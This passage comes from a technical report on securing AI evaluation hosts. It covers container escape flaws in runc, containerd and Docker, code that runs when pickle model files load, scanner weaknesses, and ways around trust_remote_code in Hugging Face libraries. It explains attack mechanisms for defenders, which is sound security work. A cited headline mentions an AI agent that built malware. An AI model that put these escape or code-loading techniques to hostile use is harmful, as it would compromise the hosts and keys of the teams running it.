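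In the first, CVE-2025-31133, runc tried to hide each sensitive file by covering it with an empty device file from the container. If an attacker had replaced the empty file with a link to a sensitive one, runc made the sensitive file writable instead. CVE-2025-52565 had much the same cause but involved the container's console. CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker redirect runc's own writes, including those that apply AppArmor or SELinux, two systems of extra access rules that Linux can place on a container. Writing to the wrong setting can crash the host or make it run a program with full privileges, so all three flaws could lead to a complete escape from the container.

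All three attacks work under narrower conditions than Leaky Vessels because they require a container with custom mounts, which are extra files or directories that someone has asked runc to attach. Running public images without custom mounts did not expose a team to them. But building from a stranger's Dockerfile was enough to expose a team, because a Dockerfile can request custom mounts for its build steps. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) identifies services where users define their own containers as a likely target. An evaluation platform that accepts tasks from outside contributors fits that description.

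Sarai's advice on protection shows how much a host's configuration can matter. User namespaces, a Linux feature that can turn root inside the container into an ordinary account outside it, block the first two attacks. Running the container's program under an account other than root also blocks them. AppArmor's usual profile stops the first attack on its own, but an attacker can use the third flaw to switch AppArmor off. The developers of LXC, another container system, don't count such escapes as security flaws because they consider any container without user namespaces insecure.

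### Flaws found in 2026

An image's labels are notes, but containerd copied them to the container without checking them, and some add-on programs act on a container's labels. Karp (2026), in *[containerd] Patch releases*, warned that an image could in this way cause a command to run on the host. The flaw, CVE-2026-53488, depends on the host having such an add-on, so the same image may be dangerous on some machines and not others.

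Another flaw Karp announced concerns checkpoint images, which store the state of a running container so that it can continue later. Someone with permission to start containers on a Kubernetes cluster could use a checkpoint image to make containerd download a malicious image and give it any local tag. If another job on that machine then specified that tag and was configured to allow a local copy, it would run the attacker's image, even though the publisher's tag in the registry had not changed.

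Three teams found the label flaw independently. Two of them used AI models, Anthropic's researchers with Claude and a Google security team with Gemini. At least nine people or teams reported a third containerd flaw, which exposed host files through a container's logs. Since so many defenders found the same flaw, attackers may have found it too.

A runc flaw from June 2026 had a much smaller effect. By replacing a standard directory with a link, an image could make runc delete host files with one particular name or create a few fixed links on the host. Sarai (2026) rated the flaw 3.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-41579* because the attacker could not choose what the links pointed to. Docker users were safe because Docker puts its own layer over that directory, but users of containerd and Podman, another container engine, were not. Whether a host is at risk can therefore depend on the software that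 calls runc as well as the runc version.

Copying files into or out of a container can also be dangerous, and test programs routinely do both to add a model's patch or retrieve results. When a user copied a compressed archive into a container, Docker Engine looked for the decompression program among the container's files instead of the host's, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41567* (2026). A malicious image could supply its own version, which then ran with the engine's full privileges. OSV's *CVE-2026-41567* suggests not copying compressed archives into containers made from untrusted images until the engine is updated.

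A separate flaw in Docker's copy command, CVE-2026-17106, could let a malicious container create or overwrite files on the host during copying. NHS Digital's *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality* reported that Docker had released security updates and warned that attack code was public. A test program that uses the command to collect results from every container would give each of the 500 images a chance to exploit the flaw.

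| Flaw | What the attacker controls | Affected versions | Corrected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc, CVE-2024-21626 | Working directory | Up to 1.1.11 | 1.1.12 |
| BuildKit, Leaky Vessels | Build steps | Up to 0.12.4 | 0.12.5 |
| NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | Environment variables | Up to 1.17.7 (before 1.17.5, only with CDI) | 1.17.8 |
| runc, CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52881 | Files in the container, with custom mounts | All earlier versions | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 |
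| runc, CVE-2025-52565 | The same | From 1.0.0-rc3 | The same |
| containerd, CVE-2026-53488 | Labels | Earlier releases in each series | 1.7.33, 2.0.10, 2.1.9, 2.2.5, 2.3.2 |
| runc, CVE-2026-41579 | A link in place of a directory | Earlier releases, but not under Docker | 1.3.6, 1.4.3, 1.5.0-rc.3 |
| Docker Engine, CVE-2026-41567 | A decompression program | Before 29.5.1 | 29.5.1 |

### Who can change a benchmark's images

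Benchmarks distribute their task environments either as finished images or as instructions for building them. Epoch AI publishes finished images for SWE-bench Verified, while Terminal-Bench, a newer benchmark of command-line tasks, supplies a Dockerfile with each task. Finished images save time and give every user the same files, as long as the tags keep pointing to the same images. A Dockerfile lets the team read the build steps, but building from it exposes the team's host to the build flaws above, and the result can change whenever an outside package changes.

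Several parties can change a finished image. The owner of the registry account can move the image's tags, and so can anyone who steals the account's publishing token or takes over the build system. The registry's operator and whoever controls the team's cache can serve different content. A change to Ubuntu or a Python package reaches an image only when the publisher rebuilds it.

If someone moves a tag to a malicious image, the new code runs the next time the sandbox starts, and it can try to escape through the flaws in the table if the host is behind on updates. It can also do harm without escaping. For example, SWE-bench uses the task's own container to run the tests that check a model's bug fix. Whoever controls the image can change the tests, or the tool that runs them, so that wrong answers pass, or leave the corrected source code where the model will find it.

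A change made in good faith can also distort the result. Suppose the publisher rebuilds the images and a newer library breaks the tests in 10 of the 500 tasks. A model that used to solve all ten would lose two percentage points, which can be as much as the gap between two competing models. The team would notice the change only if it had recorded which image each task used.

Security updates on the host can have a similar effect. Sarai reports that early versions of the November 2025 fixes sometimes prevented containers from starting on a very busy machine. In his harshest test this happened about 3 percent of the time, which would be 15 tasks out of 500. The released version fixed the problem, but some vendors had received the earlier one. A test program should therefore record containers that failed to start separately from tasks the model failed.

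Task images also contain old software on purpose, because they recreate a project as it was before someone fixed the bug. A vulnerability scanner may report hundreds of known flaws in such an image, but updating the packages could make the task invalid. Most of those flaws matter little to an evaluator, since they would let an attacker take over a program inside a container that already runs untrusted code, but it is worth updating the host's software promptly.

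### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Ordinary containers have no kernel of their own and share the host's. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. A hostile program in a container can therefore escape through a kernel flaw even if runc and the engine have no flaws. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities were published in 2026 by early October. An attacker needs only one that works, but the number overstates the danger because many of these flaws are in parts of the kernel that a container cannot reach. One example in the article requires control over the whole system's network settings, which containers don't have by default.

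gVisor, which Google developed, puts another program between the container and the host's kernel. That program answers most of the container's requests itself and passes only a limited set on to the host. A hostile program would first have to take over gVisor and then find a flaw that it could reach from there. The cost is that some software runs more slowly or not at all, which can itself change a benchmark's results.

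A virtual machine has its own kernel and simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine, and needs another flaw in the simulated hardware, or in the part of the host that serves it, to reach the host. After its work on the NVIDIA toolkit, Wiz recommended using at least one barrier stronger than containers, such as virtualization.

How much a virtual machine helps against a hostile image depends on where the engine runs:

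| Arrangement | What the image's programs must break to reach the host | What a flaw in unpacking or in the engine gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | runc's setup or the host's kernel | The host |
| gVisor | gVisor, then its limited access to the host's kernel | The host, because the host's engine still unpacks the image |
| Virtual machine, image unpacked on the host | The virtual machine's barrier | The host |
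| Virtual machine with its own engine | The container, then the virtual machine's barrier | The virtual machine only |

The last arrangement is the only one in which the virtual machine also confines attacks that exploit flaws in unpacking, building and copying. A team that isolates the running program more strongly but lets the host unpack 500 public images is still exposed to flaws in unpacking.

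Virtual machines have flaws too. In October 2026, the researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed an escape from Firecracker, Amazon's program for running small virtual machines. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, the fault was in the host kernel's network code, which handles packets from the virtual machine, so only a host update and a restart could fix it. Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without the companion program that normally restricts it, so a properly configured host would have limited the damage. Amazon said its own cloud services were not affected. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the flaw exposed about 32 bytes of the host's memory per packet in tests against the live sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud company.

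The Firecracker escape took far more effort than the NVIDIA one. Exploiting the NVIDIA flaw took only a three-line Dockerfile and one malicious file, while the Firecracker escape relied on a long chain of steps and came out of a contest with prizes of up to a million dollars. Two cases are too few to establish how much harder virtual machines are to break in general. Yibelo's team used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so such work may become easier.

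In the invented example, the team could run one virtual machine on each of its eight hosts, with a container engine inside it. If an image's code escaped its container, it would reach the other tasks in the same virtual machine, including any results stored there, but not the model or the access keys on the host. Giving every task its own virtual machine would protect the other tasks as well, but the team would have to start 500 of them.

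## Model files that run code when loaded

In the invented example, the model loads directly on each of the eight hosts, outside the containers and virtual machines that confine the task images. A model file is mostly numbers, and some formats hold little else. Others also hold instructions for rebuilding the model, which the loading library runs with the permissions of the user loading the model. The most common of these formats is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file.

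### Pickle as a small program

A model in memory is a nested structure of layers, settings and arrays of numbers, often built from classes that one library defines. Pickle can save nearly all of this without extra work by the programmer, which is a large part of why PyTorch and other libraries use it. It writes a list of instructions for rebuilding the structure. When someone loads the file, an interpreter inside Python follows the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values where each instruction adds or removes items at the top.

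Most pickle instructions only create numbers, text and lists, but some import a Python function or class by name, and others call it. Harmless files need both kinds. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that saves an array of weights as the name of a function and the name of a file. When the saved array is loaded, pickle calls the function, which reads the weights from that file. The format doesn't limit which function a file may name, so an attacker can choose one that runs system commands.

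A pickle file that prints a word on loading needs only five instructions:

| Step | Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `GLOBAL` | Imports Python's `print` function | `print` |
| 2 | `BINUNICODE` | Adds the word | `print`, `"hello"` |
| 3 | `TUPLE1` | Wraps the word as a set of arguments | `print`, `("hello",)` |
| 4 | `REDUCE` | Removes both items, calls `print` with the word and adds the result | `None` |
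| 5 | `STOP` | Returns the top item to the program that loaded the file | Empty |

The word appears on the screen at step 4, while the loading function is still running. The user receives an object only at step 5, so they cannot examine the model before the call happens. Here the object is `None`, Python's empty value, because `print` returns nothing.

An attacker would normally add the call to a file that also builds a working model, so that the victim notices nothing. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the loading of one malicious model from Hugging Face through 258 steps, only two of which belonged to the attack. A pickle file can also replace one of the model's functions with malicious code that runs when the team first uses the model.

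A file's name often doesn't show that the file contains pickle data. PyTorch usually puts this data inside a ZIP archive with an extension such as `.pt` or `.bin`. Qin and colleagues had to check 13 extensions when searching for pickle files.

### Restricted loading in PyTorch

PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has an option called `weights_only` that replaces the ordinary pickle interpreter with a stricter one. The stricter interpreter allows a short list of functions and classes that models commonly need and stops with an error if a file refers to anything else. It would reject the "hello" file at step 1, because `print` is not on the list. PyTorch introduced the option in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

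Until then, careful users had to turn on `weights_only` themselves, and it did not fully protect them. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with the setting on. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, argues in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) that people used the setting because they knew that loading without it was unsafe. The flaw is rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Evaluation teams sometimes keep an old version of PyTorch to reproduce a published result, and on those machines the setting still can't be trusted.

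A different kind of flaw followed in January 2026. According to GCVE's *GHSA-63CW-57P8-FM3P* (2026), the strict interpreter didn't check that some instructions used the right type of object, or that an array's declared size matched the data in the file. A malicious file could therefore corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code without calling a forbidden function. Using memory corruption to run code usually takes much more skill than naming a function in a pickle file, but a list of permitted functions can't prevent it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists 2.10.0 as the first fixed version.

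*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) also got past the list of permitted classes by replacing one of them with a hostile class. However, the victim first had to install the researchers' package, and a hostile package can run code without a model.

Restricted loading also rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of these, or 15.4 percent, at least one file needed a function outside PyTorch's allowlist. Those 219 repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in one month.

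Whether a model loads depends largely on the library that produced it. In a separate test of 252 harmless models, Kellas and colleagues could load all 76 from sentence_transformers, a text library, but none of the 51 built with YOLOv11, a family of vision models from Ultralytics.

Users can add functions to PyTorch's list of permitted functions, but they have to judge whether each one is safe. With some libraries, that decision is already made. Flair, a text analysis library, turns `weights_only` off inside its own loading function because its models need functions that PyTorch doesn't permit. Loading a model through Flair therefore uses unrestricted pickle, whatever PyTorch's default is, and users can't see this in their own code.

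### Safetensors

In 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a file format designed to store only a model's arrays. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, a block of text that lists each array's name, number type and shape, and the offsets where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file is the raw numbers.

Suppose the first array has two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the array takes 24 bytes, and its header entry gives 0 and 24 as the start and end positions. The loading library reads the entry, then reads those 24 bytes as a two-by-three array.

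The safetensors format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the library never has to call anything that the file names. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) concludes that this layout "prevents code execution entirely". That is a fair description of the format, but a program that reads it could still have a bug, such as trusting a wrong position in the header. Kellas and colleagues consider safetensors secure after independent audits, which make such a bug less likely but can't rule it out.

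Safetensors protects only the file that uses it. A repository can also contain settings and Python files, which the next section covers, and it often contains a pickle copy of the same weights for older software, as Meta's Llama 3.1 does. Kellas and colleagues also found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle file of training settings. A team that chooses a repository because it offers safetensors should therefore check which files its software opens.

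The safetensors format also doesn't protect against harmful weights. Someone who has trained a model to write insecure code can publish it as a valid safetensors file.

### GGUF, Keras, TensorFlow and ONNX

GGUF, a file format from 2023, is popular for running language models quickly. It stores the weights together with the information needed to run them, which can include a chat template. The template puts a conversation into the layout a chat model needs, with markers that show who is speaking. The template is written in Jinja, a small language with loops and conditions, so the program that runs the model has to execute it.

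In 2024, llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models from Python, ran the Jinja chat templates stored in model files without restrictions. A malicious template could reach Python functions and run commands on the host (CVE-2024-34359). The developers fixed this by switching to Jinja's sandboxed mode, which blocks access to dangerous functions.

Kellas and colleagues nevertheless place GGUF among the formats with no known dangerous operations. The flaw doesn't contradict that classification, because GGUF only stores the template as text, and the flaw was in the program that executed it. A team that had approved GGUF as a safe format in early 2024 would still have been exposed.

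Keras, a library for building neural networks, has had a problem closer to pickle's. It lets developers define a "Lambda" layer from any Python function, and older Keras files stored that function inside the model, so loading the model could run the function. The US vulnerability centre CERT/CC published an advisory about this in 2024 (CVE-2024-3660).

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, has a format called SavedModel that stores a model as a graph of operations. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) considers it inherently safer than pickle because, unlike a Lambda layer, it can't directly run arbitrary Python code. However, some ordinary TensorFlow operations read files or contact other machines. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) cites research in which malicious models used such operations to leak files and gain access to a command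 line. When Kellas and colleagues reviewed the formats in 2025, they knew of no real attacks that did this.

Security flaws in ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, have mainly involved file paths. An ONNX model can keep its weights in separate files and list their paths. Older versions of the ONNX library did not check those paths properly, so a model could make the library read a file elsewhere on the machine. This could pull private data from the host into the model, but it doesn't run code.

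### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues surveyed the formats on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9 percent of the 16,661 repositories contained pickle files. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the period.

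The download figure overstates how often people load pickle. About 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the count doesn't record which file people used. The remaining 400 million or so came from repositories that offered pickle and none of the safer formats.

Qin and colleagues later found a much lower share. Of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, 929 (9.3 percent) contained pickle. Kellas and colleagues had counted popular repositories of every age, not just new ones, so the difference between the two shares does not measure how much pickle use fell. The lower figure does suggest that people who publish new models increasingly choose other formats. Older models remain in use, though, and the most popular new pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month. OpenAI, NVIDIA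 and IBM published some of the new pickle files.

An evaluation team is more likely to encounter pickle files if it compares current models with older ones or uses a vision or audio model as part of a task.

### How well scanners work

Scanners are the most widely used protection against malicious pickle files. A typical scanner reads the file's instructions without executing them, collects the names of the functions the file would import, and compares them with a list. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models and shows the results beside the files.

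Two studies tested scanners on models that the researchers had already identified as harmless or malicious. Kellas and colleagues used 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. Of the malicious models, 82 came from earlier searches of Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, some of them from the earlier collection.

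| Test | Tool | Harmless models flagged or refused | Malicious models missed | Files the tool could not process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ModelScan | 6.3% | 10.7% | Not reported |
| 2025 | ModelTracer | 0% | 47.6% | Not reported |
| 2025 | PyTorch's `weights_only` | 37.7% | 0% | Not applicable |
| 2025 | PickleBall | 20.2% | 0% | Not applicable |
| 2026 | ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 218 of 1,051 |
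| 2026 | PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 18 of 1,051 |
| 2026 | Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 12 of 1,051 |
| 2026 | DITTO | 0.7% | 0% | None |

ModelScan uses a list of forbidden functions, Fickling uses a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan uses both. ModelTracer loads the model and monitors what it does. `weights_only` and PickleBall are restricted loaders, so their entries in the third column show harmless models that failed to load.

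The percentages for 2026, including PickleScan's perfect score for malicious files, leave out files that a scanner could not process. The omitted files included seven malicious ones packaged in ways that PyTorch can read but none of the three older scanners could. If an automated job treats a failed scan as a pass, all seven get through. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason.

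JFrog, which sells model scanning, found three flaws in PickleScan. Its researchers took files that should have triggered an alarm and changed details that PyTorch ignores. In one case, PickleScan relied on the file extension, while PyTorch checked the contents. In another, a damaged checksum stopped PickleScan from scanning an archive that PyTorch would still load. The third flaw, in how PickleScan compared names with its list, led it to label a dangerous function merely suspicious. JFrog reported the flaws in June 2025, and version 0.0.31 fixed them that September.

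A missing warning on Hugging Face can also mean that no scan succeeded. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified, 685 had no valid result from Hugging Face's pickle scan. The researchers inspected those files and found nothing malicious.

They also inspected the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found them all harmless. Most were Ultralytics models that used `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches part of an object by name and that attackers also use. One file had about 600,000 downloads a month, so its users had either not seen the label or learned to ignore it.

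False alarms are a bigger problem for a hub than for a team with one model to check, which can simply investigate the alarm. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face, or about four in 10,000. If pickle files had the same rate, a scanner with PickleScan's error rate would raise about 2,900 false alarms in 10,000 files that included only four malicious ones, and even DITTO would raise about 70. The rate among pickle files is probably higher, since the uploads included safer formats, but false alarms would still far outnumber real ones.

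Ali and Case also ran four existing scanners on the 41 malicious models:

| Scanner | Share of the 41 it detected |
|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% |
| PickleScan | 56% |
| Fickling | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 93% |

These results are much worse than those in the earlier table, especially for ModelScan. The difference in samples probably explains much of the gap. Many of the malicious models in the older collections had been public for years, so scanner developers had time to add those models' functions to the lists, whereas the 41 were new. Some of the 41 may also have been in formats that a given scanner can't read. The real detection rates could be even lower, because the comparison includes only models that Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, had caught.

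ModelShield loads each model in a controlled environment, runs it on made-up input and records its requests to the operating system. It raised no false alarms on the collection from *PickleBall*. But it can detect only what happens during the test, so it misses code that runs only on a certain date or input. It also has to run the suspicious model, so it should be used on a machine with nothing to steal.

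DITTO lets PyTorch locate the pickle data, then avoids running the attack by simulating the instructions without calling any risky function. It asks a language model whether the suspicious calls look like normal loading. DITTO works well in its developers' own tests, but its results depend on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker could also write text into the file to mislead the language model. The developers tried one such trick, which failed, but they accept that a more sophisticated one might work.

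### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A list of forbidden functions has to include every function an attacker could use, because one omission is enough to let an attack through. Python's standard library and the usual machine-learning packages contain thousands of functions, and many can indirectly run a command or open a file. Attackers can also download the scanner and test a file against it as often as they like before publishing.

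ModelScan missed nine files in the 2025 test. Five used functions that were not on its list, and three fetched their harmful code from elsewhere during loading, so the scanned files didn't contain it. The last hid its code after the point where the scanner stopped reading, although that code needed another file to run.

If developers leave a function off a list of permitted functions, a harmless model may fail to load and someone will complain, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden functions may go unnoticed until an attack succeeds. A permitted list can still let attacks through. If it included `getattr` so that Ultralytics models could load, an attacker might use that function to reach others that the list was meant to exclude. An attacker might also combine permitted functions to do harm, although neither Kellas and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues knew of an attack that did this with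 PyTorch's list.

JFrog prefers forbidden lists that a research team keeps up to date. It argues that strict permitted lists slow people down and encourage them to turn the protection off. JFrog has a commercial interest in this view, but Flair's developers did turn the protection off. However, the argument is about convenience, and JFrog's own findings show how easily a forbidden list can fail.

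*PickleBall* tries to reduce the drawbacks of permitted lists by making a separate one for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which classes and functions its models need. It then allows a file to import several hundred of them but to call only about 60. Many models refer to functions that they never need, so if a file refers to anything else, PickleBall supplies a placeholder that causes an error only if the program later uses it.

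With these lists, 79.8 percent of the harmless models loaded and worked, compared with 62.3 percent under PyTorch's own list, and none of the 84 malicious models ran its code. Most of the remaining failures were YOLOv11 models. Only 15 of the 51 YOLOv11 models loaded, and the others often failed because their files used inconsistent names for the library's functions. The added loading time was negligible. The method isn't yet fully automatic, because the researchers had to adjust the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them.

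### Who is responsible for code that runs on loading

Developers of pickle and the libraries that use it can reasonably say that users have had plenty of warning. Python's manual has a warning about pickle, and security researchers have publicised the danger since at least 2011. On this view, a user who loads a stranger's pickle file has chosen to run a stranger's program, and the library has done what its documentation describes.

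A counterargument is that most users don't think of a model as a program, and the tools encourage them not to. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a survey in which security claims in documentation strongly influenced how safe practitioners felt. It also reports previously unknown vulnerabilities in frameworks and hubs that advertised secure sharing.

PyTorch's developers seem to distinguish documented behaviour from flaws, as the first section does. They left unrestricted loading available as an option and never presented it as safe. But they had presented `weights_only` as protection, and they treated both ways around it as vulnerabilities, with public advisories and corrected versions. Hugging Face puts more of the burden on users. In the cases above, it published its scanners' warnings but left the flagged files available, so users could still download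 21 that were harmless.

The distinction is harder to apply to libraries such as Flair. Its developers had a practical reason to turn the protection off, and PyTorch permits it. But the person loading the model may know only that recent versions of PyTorch are safe by default, and so has hardly accepted a risk that Flair's developers chose for them. Lambda layers in Keras are a similar case, because saving a function inside a model was an intended feature but still received a vulnerability number.

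A tool that checks installed software against lists of known vulnerabilities will report an old version of PyTorch, but because of this dispute it will usually miss a library that deliberately loads pickle files without restrictions. Someone on the team has to check the library's code or documentation for that.

In the invented example, the team could load only the safetensors version of the model on its eight hosts. If the publisher offers only pickle, the team could load it once on a separate machine without keys or network access, save the arrays as safetensors and copy that file to the hosts. Any malicious code in the pickle file would run on the separate machine, and the hosts would receive only numbers. This works for models whose code is already in a library the team trusts, but it is harder for models like YOLOv11, whose pickle files also describe how the parts of the model fit together.

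## Code and settings shipped beside the model weights

Converting a model to safetensors removes the code from its weights file but doesn't change the settings and Python files beside it. In the invented example, the library reads these files on all eight hosts before it reads any weights.

| File in the repository | Purpose | How it can lead to code or commands |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | Describes the model's structure | Can name Python classes for the library to import |
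| Python files | Define a structure that the library lacks | Run when the library imports them |
| Tokenizer settings | Control how text becomes the numbers a model reads | Can also name Python classes |
| Chat template | Lays out a conversation for the model | Can add instructions that the user never sees |
| README | Explains how to use the model | Can tell people to run a script |

### How a configuration file leads to code

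Weights are useless without code that defines how to combine them. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, includes this code for many model designs. If a model uses one of them, `config.json` gives the design's name, such as `llama`, and the library uses its own code. A developer with a new design can instead put Python files in the repository and add an `auto_map` entry to `config.json` to tell the library which class to take from each file.

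When a user loads such a model with the standard function, `from_pretrained`, the library goes through five steps:

1. It downloads `config.json` and finds the `auto_map` entry.
2. It checks whether the user has allowed remote code with the option `trust_remote_code=True`.
3. If so, it downloads the Python file, along with any other files from the repository that the first one needs.
4. It imports the file, which runs the code in it.
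5. It creates the model from the class in the file and then loads the weights.

Malicious code can run at step 4, so the format of the weights makes no difference. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an upload that worked this way. The account that uploaded it later published a second model with no weights.

An `auto_map` entry can also point to a Python file in a different repository. Someone who reads every file in the model's repository will then miss the code that runs. Pinning the model's version doesn't pin that code, and Transformers has a separate option, `code_revision`, to pin the code.

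### What trust_remote_code permits

The switch is off by default. If the library has its own code for the design, it uses that and ignores the repository's Python files. Otherwise it asks the user for permission or stops with an error.

Turning the switch on gives the repository's code all the permissions of the account that loads the model. The library runs that code whether or not anyone has reviewed it, and unless the user asks for a particular version, it runs whatever the publisher has in the repository that day.

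People often have a good reason to turn the switch on. An evaluation team may want to test a model in the week of its release, when Transformers doesn't yet support its architecture. The team can then read the Python files, which are often short, and request exactly the version it has read. This takes an engineer some time, but it is much safer than turning the switch on for every model because one of them needs it.

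When `trust_remote_code` is off, users expect loading a model to run only the library's own code. Companies write policies based on that expectation, and automated checks search their programs for `trust_remote_code=True`. In 2026, researchers published flaws in two Hugging Face libraries that let a repository's code run even with the setting off.

### CVE-2026-4372 in Transformers

The first flaw involved attention, the part of a language model that relates the words in a text to each other. Attention takes a lot of computing time, so developers write faster versions of it for graphics processors. These small programs are called kernels, but they are unrelated to operating system kernels. Developers can publish them on the hub, and Transformers can download and import them if the user has installed the optional `kernels` package.

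Pluto Security, which found the flaw, explains in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* how a settings file could make the library download and run code. Transformers copied almost every field of `config.json` into its own settings, including fields that its developers meant only for internal use. One of these internal settings chose the attention code. If its value looked like a hub repository name, Transformers downloaded the package from that repository and imported it without checking `trust_remote_code`, so the model's own repository didn't have to contain any Python.

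The developers had anticipated part of the problem. The library deleted the internal field when it saved a configuration, and it overrode the public version of the same setting when it read one. But it did not delete or override the internal field when it read a downloaded file.

Pluto Security lists the affected versions as 4.56.0, released in August 2025, through 5.2.x, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security is probably right, because it traced the flaw to a specific change in 4.56.0. The disagreement matters only to teams that must stay on an older version, since 5.3.0 fixes the flaw according to both.

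The attack also required the `kernels` package, which probably reduced the risk a great deal. According to Pluto Security, users downloaded vulnerable versions of Transformers about 232 million times in the 187 days before the fix, and `kernels` about 1.7 million times. Downloads don't correspond exactly to machines, but the gap is large. Pluto Security argues that the requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because the GPU servers that hold valuable keys are the most likely to have the package. Evaluation hosts with GPUs may therefore still have been exposed, especially if someone installed Transformers with all its optional extras.

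Since version 5.3.0, Transformers has ignored the internal field, and a similar one, when it reads a configuration. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` before it imports a kernel from anywhere except `kernels-community`, an official Hugging Face organisation on the hub. The second change is stronger because it would also stop an attacker who found another way to choose the kernel. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields to a list of two forbidden ones, for much the same reason that blocklists work badly in pickle scanners.

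Hugging Face fixed the flaw quickly but was slow to warn people. Pluto Security reported it on 23 February 2026, and version 5.3.0 came out on 4 March. The public vulnerability record dates from 24 May, 81 days after the fix (GCVE, 2026). Before then, the release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" among routine changes to kernels, but didn't give its severity or mention remote code. A team that checked its packages against lists of known flaws in April would not have found this one. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly installs.

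Pluto Security sells security services, and its account is more alarming than the official severity rating of 7.8 out of 10. Pluto had proposed 9.6, which Hugging Face reduced. As evidence that the danger was real, Pluto cites a malicious repository, but that repository used a different and much cruder method.

### Checks that ran too early in Diffusers

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images and other output, has its own `trust_remote_code` switch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that Zafran Security found several ways around it. In each, the library ran its check at one point and loaded the code at another.

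| Flaw | How the check and the load came apart | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | The loader accepted a file that the check had not considered | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The repository could change after the check | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Some ways of loading skipped the step that contained the check | 8.8 |

CVE-2026-45804 was the hardest to exploit, and NixOS's *CVE-2026-45804* lists its attack complexity as high. The library sent two requests to the hub about 0.3 seconds apart, and an attack worked only if the repository changed between them. The user also had to be downloading the model for the first time, with no copy already on the machine. An attacker would have had little chance against a chosen victim, but someone who controlled a popular repository could have compromised a few of its many users.

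CVE-2026-44513 is more worrying for a careful team. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), the developers had put the check inside the function that downloads a model, so loading a model without that function, such as from a local copy, skipped the check. Downloading a repository once, storing it on a mirror and loading it from there with the switch off is normally good practice, but this flaw meant the repository's code could run anyway.

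Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, fixed all three by moving the checks to the step that loads the code. This time the warning followed within a week. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) dates the advisory for CVE-2026-44513 to 7 May. Zafran Security also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged, so there may be more.

A check of this kind is reliable only if the program makes it when it runs the code, on the exact files it is about to run. Otherwise every new feature that loads code needs its own check, and a developer will eventually forget one. Both Hugging Face libraries eventually began checking the exact files at the moment of running them, at least for the routes that researchers reported.

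Based on CVE-2026-4372 and the earlier failure of PyTorch's `weights_only`, Pluto Security recommends treating every model load as if it ran the publisher's code, whatever the settings, and loading models in a process with no valuable keys and no outside network access. That seems right for an evaluation host, where a failed switch could expose everything the account can read. Leaving the switch off is still worthwhile because it blocks any repository that relies on the documented route.

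### Different content under the same name

A program usually requests a model by account and model name, such as `openai-community/gpt2`. Each model is a Git repository, and a request by name alone returns its newest version. A program can request an older version with the `revision` option, which accepts a commit hash, a branch name or a tag name. A commit hash identifies one saved state of the repository, as a digest identifies a container image, but the owner can move a branch or tag to a different commit.

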